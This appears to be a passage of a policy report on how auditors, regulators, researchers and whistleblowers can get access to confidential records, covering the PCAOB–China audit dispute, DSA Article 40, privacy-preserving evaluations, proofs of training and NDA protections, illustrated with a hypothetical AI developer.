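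Without such a law, privileged documents can lose their privilege when they are disclosed to an auditor. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave privileged papers to a Defense Department audit agency and argued that, as a defense contractor, it had no choice. A federal appeals court decided that MIT had made a voluntary choice when it took on defense work, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. A developer that showed legal memos to a private auditor under the voluntary White House Accord would probably have an even weaker argument than MIT.

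The United States has no AI supervisor that, like a bank regulator, routinely examines companies and must keep what it learns confidential. A state could create one but could not fully copy the rule that lets banks share privileged documents with regulators without waiving privilege. Federal courts hear copyright cases and apply federal law to decide whether a company has waived privilege, so a developer would need protection from Congress. Even then, the rule would cover only privileged legal documents, and most dataset inventories and acquisition logs are not privileged.

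### Why US inspectors could not read Chinese audit papers

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on US exchanges. These firms must register with the board and agree to produce documents it requests. To check a firm's work, the board's inspectors read its work papers, which record the evidence the firm collected and the conclusions it drew. These papers also contain a great deal of confidential information about the firm's client.

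Chinese law kept U.S. audit inspectors out. Lee (2022), in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, explains that rules from 2009 required official approval before a foreign regulator could inspect on site. The rules also required either that Chinese authorities lead the inspection or that the foreign regulator rely on their results. A 2016 trial inspection of one firm failed because the authorities withheld or redacted papers that they said might contain sensitive information or state secrets.

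A revision of China's Securities Law took effect in March 2020. Article 177, reproduced in Sidley's *Changes in Chinese Securities Law and Draft Data Security Law* (2020), bars anyone from sending documents about securities business out of the country without official consent. An auditor could therefore have broken the law by sending such papers abroad, even with its client's written permission. A compelled-disclosure exception in the auditor's contract would not have lifted the statutory ban.

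US regulators had already tried to penalize the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms, which refused to hand over work papers, citing state secrecy law. In January 2014 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered a six-month suspension, which could have left more than 200 Chinese companies without an auditor, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Impact of Chinese State Secrecy Laws on Foreign-Listed Companies*. The affiliates, which could not change the Chinese law that kept them from complying, appealed and later settled.

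China's securities regulator denied obstructing U.S. access to audit papers. Its chairman, Yi Huiman, said that the papers should be shared through cooperation between regulators and that joint inspections were common practice, according to Caixin Global's *China Was Never an Obstacle to U.S. Getting Audit Working Papers* (2020). The PCAOB had accepted similar arrangements with more than 20 foreign authorities. But it objected that Chinese officials insisted on reviewing the papers first and would not complete or carry out an agreement, according to Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021).

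### The threat of delisting and the 2022 agreement

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese company listed on Nasdaq, admitted that it had inflated its sales by about $310 million. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign authority prevented the PCAOB from inspecting its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. The act moved the threat from auditors to their clients, whose access to US investors mattered more to the Chinese government.

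On December 16, 2021, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) formally concluded that it could not completely inspect or investigate audit firms based in mainland China and Hong Kong. Fifteen of those firms had signed audit reports for 191 public companies together worth about $1.9 trillion (PCAOB, 2021).

The board and the Chinese authorities signed an access agreement on August 26, 2022. They did not publish it, as the law firm Davis Polk points out, so outsiders had to rely on each side's summary. Lee found that the two sides emphasized different things.

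| Subject | US description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Work papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and transfer them |
| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to everyone involved in the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Use of the information | The SEC may use it for any purpose, including enforcement | Oversight applies to audit firms, not the listed companies |

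The agreement also allowed inspectors to see certain restricted data only in a controlled setting, although they could keep information they needed.

Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, among the most sensitive, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. Lee thought this probably meant that the Chinese government put national security ahead of the benefits of a US listing. A threat of exclusion can therefore lead some companies to leave the market without opening their records.

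### What the first inspections found

The PCAOB tested the agreement that autumn. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Hong Kong. Without consulting Chinese officials, the inspectors chose eight audits, including some of state-owned companies and others of companies in sensitive industries. They added one of the eight after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. Chinese authorities supplied the papers and arranged the interviews without withholding or redacting anything, according to PCAOB (2022). On December 15 the board withdrew its 2021 finding, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban.

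In 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In each case the inspectors believed the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its work. These deficiencies do not mean the clients' accounts were wrong.

*Audits With Deficiencies Rose for Second Year In a Row* reports that about 40% of all the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2022 had deficiencies this serious, compared with seven of the eight inspected at these two firms. If the firms' true rate were also 40%, a random sample of eight would contain at least seven deficient audits less than 1% of the time (8 × 0.4⁷ × 0.6 + 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0085). But the sample was not random, because the inspectors deliberately chose risky and previously restricted audits. The board also says that first inspections in other countries produced similar results. The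 Chinese secrecy rules had probably concealed weak audits, but eight cases cannot show how common these were.

The public reports do not identify the clients whose audits were deficient. The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Like readers of the FTC's report on AI partnerships, investors learn about the general problem but often not which company it affects.

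### Access since 2022

Inspections have continued, but they still depend on Chinese consent. In 2024 auditors needed approval from Chinese regulators before sending work papers from the mainland to the PCAOB, according to Caixin Global's *Accounting Firms in China Required to Store Audit Data on Mainland* (2024). In July 2025 US lawmakers John Moolenaar and Rick Scott asked the SEC and PCAOB for a briefing and argued that the arrangement did not adequately protect investors (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Scott Demand Answers from SEC and PCAOB*).

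The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited mainland China in October 2026 and watched inspectors work in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement while Washington examines it more closely. If China blocked access again, the board could issue a new finding and restart the countdown.

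By March 2025, at least 13 Chinese companies had voluntarily left US exchanges. The total value of those still listed had fallen from $2.1 trillion to $1.09 trillion, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies*. Falling share prices could account for much of that decline, so it is a poor measure of what the delisting threat cost.

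### What an AI law would need

An AI law could copy this approach only if regulators could exclude a company from a market. The European AI Office can take a model off the EU market, but US regulators have no general power to do this. Exclusion would also work less well for models with public weights. If the United States banned Moonshot from selling Kimi K2.5 until inspectors saw its training records, American companies could still use copies they had already downloaded. The law would have to restrict products built on the model, such as Cursor's Composer 2, which might hurt Cursor more than Moonshot.

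The PCAOB can also revoke an audit firm's registration, a penalty that most AI regulators lack. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the board revoked the registrations of 97 firms in November 2026, the largest such group in its history. An AI law could similarly require provenance auditors to register and consent to inspection. It could also require developers to obtain their suppliers' consent before releasing a model. Neither requirement would override a foreign law that barred the records from leaving the country.

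The board's inspectors can also judge the work papers against established auditing standards. AI auditors have no equally accepted test of how much evidence proves that a developer had the right to use a dataset. Two auditors with complete access to Larkfield's files might disagree about whether the transcript vendor's written assurance was enough, or whether Larkfield should have checked who recorded the calls.

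## Researcher access and protection for people bound by NDAs

US regulators gained access to Chinese audit files because they had the power to carry out their threat of delisting. University researchers have no such power over a company, and neither do data labelers who know where a dataset came from but have signed an NDA. Both groups depend on laws that grant access to records or protect people who disclose what they know.

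### Who can request platform data in the EU

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets "vetted researchers" request nonpublic data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with more than 45 million users in the EU). The research must concern systemic risks, such as illegal content or harm to elections, or the measures companies take to reduce them.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Applicants must explain why they need the data and how they would protect it. They must also belong to a research organization, declare that they are independent of relevant commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge, so a commercial audit firm would not normally qualify.

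The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform is established, decides who gets access, not the platform. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, encourages researchers based in the EU to apply through their own country's regulator, but the Irish regulator makes the final decision.

The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide on an application. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets a deadline and the conditions of access. This demand would probably trigger the compelled-disclosure exception in a supplier's contract.

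### How a platform can object

A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request. Under the law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, it can do so only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that disclosure would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". It must also propose an alternative.

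The regulator then considers the evidence for the objection, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access would prevent it. The European Commission says commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers see the data, for example by adding security requirements, and should not lead to automatic refusal.

A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation, which can last up to 40 working days and which the platform must pay for. The regulator can decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The platform can also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, warns that a platform in Ireland may have to appeal quickly if it believes the researcher is not entitled to any data.

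A platform cannot object to disclosure solely because it promised a supplier confidentiality. If it holds a licensed archive, it cannot claim to lack access, so it would have to argue that disclosure would expose confidential information. The regulation requires the regulator to consider the interests of the platform and its users, but does not mention suppliers or give them a formal role in the dispute.

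If the data is sensitive, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, run by the platform or a third party, where researchers analyze the data without taking it away. The operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep logs, guard against unauthorized copying and provide enough computing power for the project. The regulator can also consider an NDA between the lead researcher and the platform, which would help the researcher get access.

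### Applications and access in 2026

The application portal opened on October 28, 2025. A team that applied for TikTok data that day was rejected on February 19, 2026, for failing five of seven criteria, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 20, but none had obtained access. Regulators still had not approved an application by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

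Platforms therefore had no approved request to contest on trade secret grounds. The delays so far come from the vetting process and are little evidence of whether confidentiality contracts would stop researchers later.

Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, and platforms handle those applications themselves. According to a March 2026 post on snurb.info, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. These figures probably concern public data, since regulators had not approved any requests for nonpublic data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for DSA violations that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that US House Republicans published the decision and called it censorship.

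### Whether Article 40 covers AI training data

Researchers can use Article 40 only for services the Commission has designated, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. Larkfield is far too small to be designated, so researchers could not use Article 40 to study Heron.

OpenAI is a more promising case. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to its *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The DSA gives newly designated services four months before their duties apply, so OpenAI's will begin around the end of the year.

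It is unclear whether those duties extend to training data. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms can exploit this by reading the word narrowly. The Commission's examples include data used to personalize recommendations and data on content moderation systems. Some of that could be training data for a platform's own algorithms. The list does not mention text used to train language models, but it is not exhaustive.

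A researcher would have to show that the training data was necessary to study a systemic risk. Someone studying ChatGPT's answers about elections might ask which news sources OpenAI had trained it on. OpenAI could reply that the DSA regulates its search service, not how it built the underlying model. A regulator or court would have to settle the question.

### Queries that run inside the owner's system

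Researchers can sometimes learn from a dataset without seeing it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot with the French video platform Dailymotion, which used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data in the same format, so that they could write and test their code. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation of their question. Dailymotion approved the code, ran it on the real data and returned the result. According to the result, Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

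Larkfield could use the same method to let a safety researcher count test questions in the newspaper archive. Beers and Toner report that the Dailymotion pilot avoided extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. Larkfield might still need the newspaper's consent.

The result would be reliable only if Larkfield ran the code honestly on the complete archive. Larkfield could also refuse awkward questions, because the owner in these pilots had to approve each one. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in AI evaluation, notes that an earlier version of this approach has another weakness, because it requires the owner to read all the audit code. If the code contained the test questions, Larkfield could train its next model on them.

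A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory and produces a signed record of the software it is running. It can keep an evaluator's test questions secret from the developer. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished safety prompts. The enclave was designed to keep the model's weights from the evaluators and the prompts from Google. The protection was incomplete because the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's proprietary code and Google's own services verified the signed record. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

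That pilot tested a model's answers, not its training data. If Larkfield put its archive in a similar enclave, the signed record could show which code had searched the files, but not that Larkfield had trained Heron on them or that the archive contained all of Heron's training data.

### Linking a dataset to a model

Cryptography can provide some of the missing evidence. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer publishes cryptographic hashes of its dataset and model weights but keeps both secret. The developer then produces zero-knowledge proofs, which let others check a calculation without seeing its private inputs. The first proof shows that training on that dataset produced that model, and a second can show the result of an audit question about the same data.

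In one test, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues checked whether any of about 1,000 flower photographs resembled a copyright holder's image. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph. At the same price per item, checking a billion documents would cost about $100 million. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The researchers did not test language models, and their method reveals the model's architecture.

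*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies proofs of training to language models, again without showing the auditor the weights or the data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. Its software records a short fingerprint of the model and the data at every training step, then repeats a random sample of steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. On a 2-billion-parameter model, this added at most 19% to training time.

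The sampling works well against large deceptions. If the software repeats 1% of steps and 500 steps are falsified, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But a few hundred test questions might fit into a single step, which the check would miss 99% of the time. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the software that signs the records.

Larkfield would have had to run this software while training Heron, so the software cannot help with models that already exist. These proofs also cannot show that Larkfield had the right to use a file.

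### What data workers know and what they have signed

People who collect and label data can sometimes say whether a developer had the right to use it. A contractor may remember that a supplier recorded calls without permission, even if nobody wrote it down.

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than two dozen data workers for *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), an article in New York Magazine and The Verge. He found that companies repeatedly warned them not to discuss their work, even with friends. Companies also used code names and divided projects into tiny tasks, so many workers did not know whose model they were helping to train. An auditor would not have learned much about a model's lineage from these workers, even if they had been released from their NDAs.

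Some data workers have nevertheless revealed serious problems. In January 2023, TIME's Billy Perrigo reported that Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, had collected 1,400 images for OpenAI. Sama's records labeled some of them as child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess in the United States. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication and that it had not opened the files. The story relied on internal documents and on workers who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods, a fear that a law overriding their NDAs would not have removed.

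### US protections for people who report

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that warned employees not to discuss internal investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not need to show that the form had silenced anyone. The rule also applies to private companies. In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

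The second protection, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), is part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It gives a person immunity under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a US government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosing a secret in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts with employees, contractors and consultants. A company that leaves it out cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the federal act.

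This immunity does not expressly prevent a claim for breach of contract, although courts often refuse to enforce an NDA that would conceal illegal conduct. It also may not prevent a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court let an insurer's trade secret claim proceed against an employee who had given documents to his lawyer, because he had not yet established that he met the conditions for immunity.

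SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, has stronger wording but covers fewer people. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from using contracts to stop employees from reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. Training a model on an unlicensed archive would rarely meet either condition.

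Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law committed while developing AI. It would also stop companies from using contracts to waive those rights.

### A contractor who suspects the transcripts were stolen

Suppose a US contractor cleans earnings call transcripts for the vendor that supplied Larkfield. The contractor finds signs in the vendor's files that someone used a stolen password to copy thousands of recordings from a subscription service. The contractor has signed an NDA covering all the vendor's sources and methods.

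| Recipient | What the contractor could share | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Evidence that the vendor or Larkfield misled investors about its rights to the data | Rule 21F-17 does not cover a complaint that has nothing to do with securities law |
| Another US regulator or a prosecutor | The evidence of copying, including trade secrets | The contractor must report in confidence, and only to report or investigate a violation |
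| The contractor's own lawyer | The same evidence | The purpose must be the same |
| An auditor hired by Larkfield | Public information, and anything the NDA permits | A private auditor is not a government official, so the trade secret immunity does not apply |
| A journalist | Public information, and anything the NDA does not cover | The vendor could sue over confidential details, even if they were true |

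The contractor would be wise to see a lawyer first and avoid copying unrelated files. SB 53 would not help, because the contractor is not a safety employee of a frontier developer.

The contractor can speak more safely to a prosecutor than to the auditor, even though Larkfield may have hired the auditor to find out whether its data was lawful. The vendor could remove this obstacle by allowing its workers to answer auditors' questions, and Larkfield could require the vendor to do so when it buys the data.

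Staff at the EU AI Office are not US government officials, so the trade secret immunity does not cover a report to them. A contractor working in the EU would be protected by the EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to reports of violations of the act. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

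### The safe harbor proposal for researchers who test models

Researchers who test commercial models also risk losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the developer's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules for reporting flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbor would protect them from losing their accounts, for instance by letting universities vet researchers or giving suspended users an independent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

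Companies have adopted parts of the proposal in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" by Longpre and colleagues. OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, although Longpre and colleagues considered the scope ambiguous. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paid selected researchers to find ways around their models' safeguards. But OpenAI's 2025 program for biological risks required participants to sign an NDA covering their prompts and findings, so they could test the model but not freely publish the results. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, released standard safe harbor terms that companies can adopt.

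Even a complete version of the proposal would protect only what researchers do with a model they can already use, and would not require developers to answer their questions. Beers and Toner treat that as a separate problem and suggest legislation that would make companies cooperate with important research they would rather refuse. Their example is a US bill that would give researchers vetted by the National Science Foundation access to social media companies' internal data.

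Suppose a researcher got Heron to reproduce three paragraphs of a newspaper article. A safe harbor would let the researcher publish the finding without losing access to Heron. Larkfield could still decline to say whether the article came from the licensed archive, a web crawl or the partner's synthetic data.
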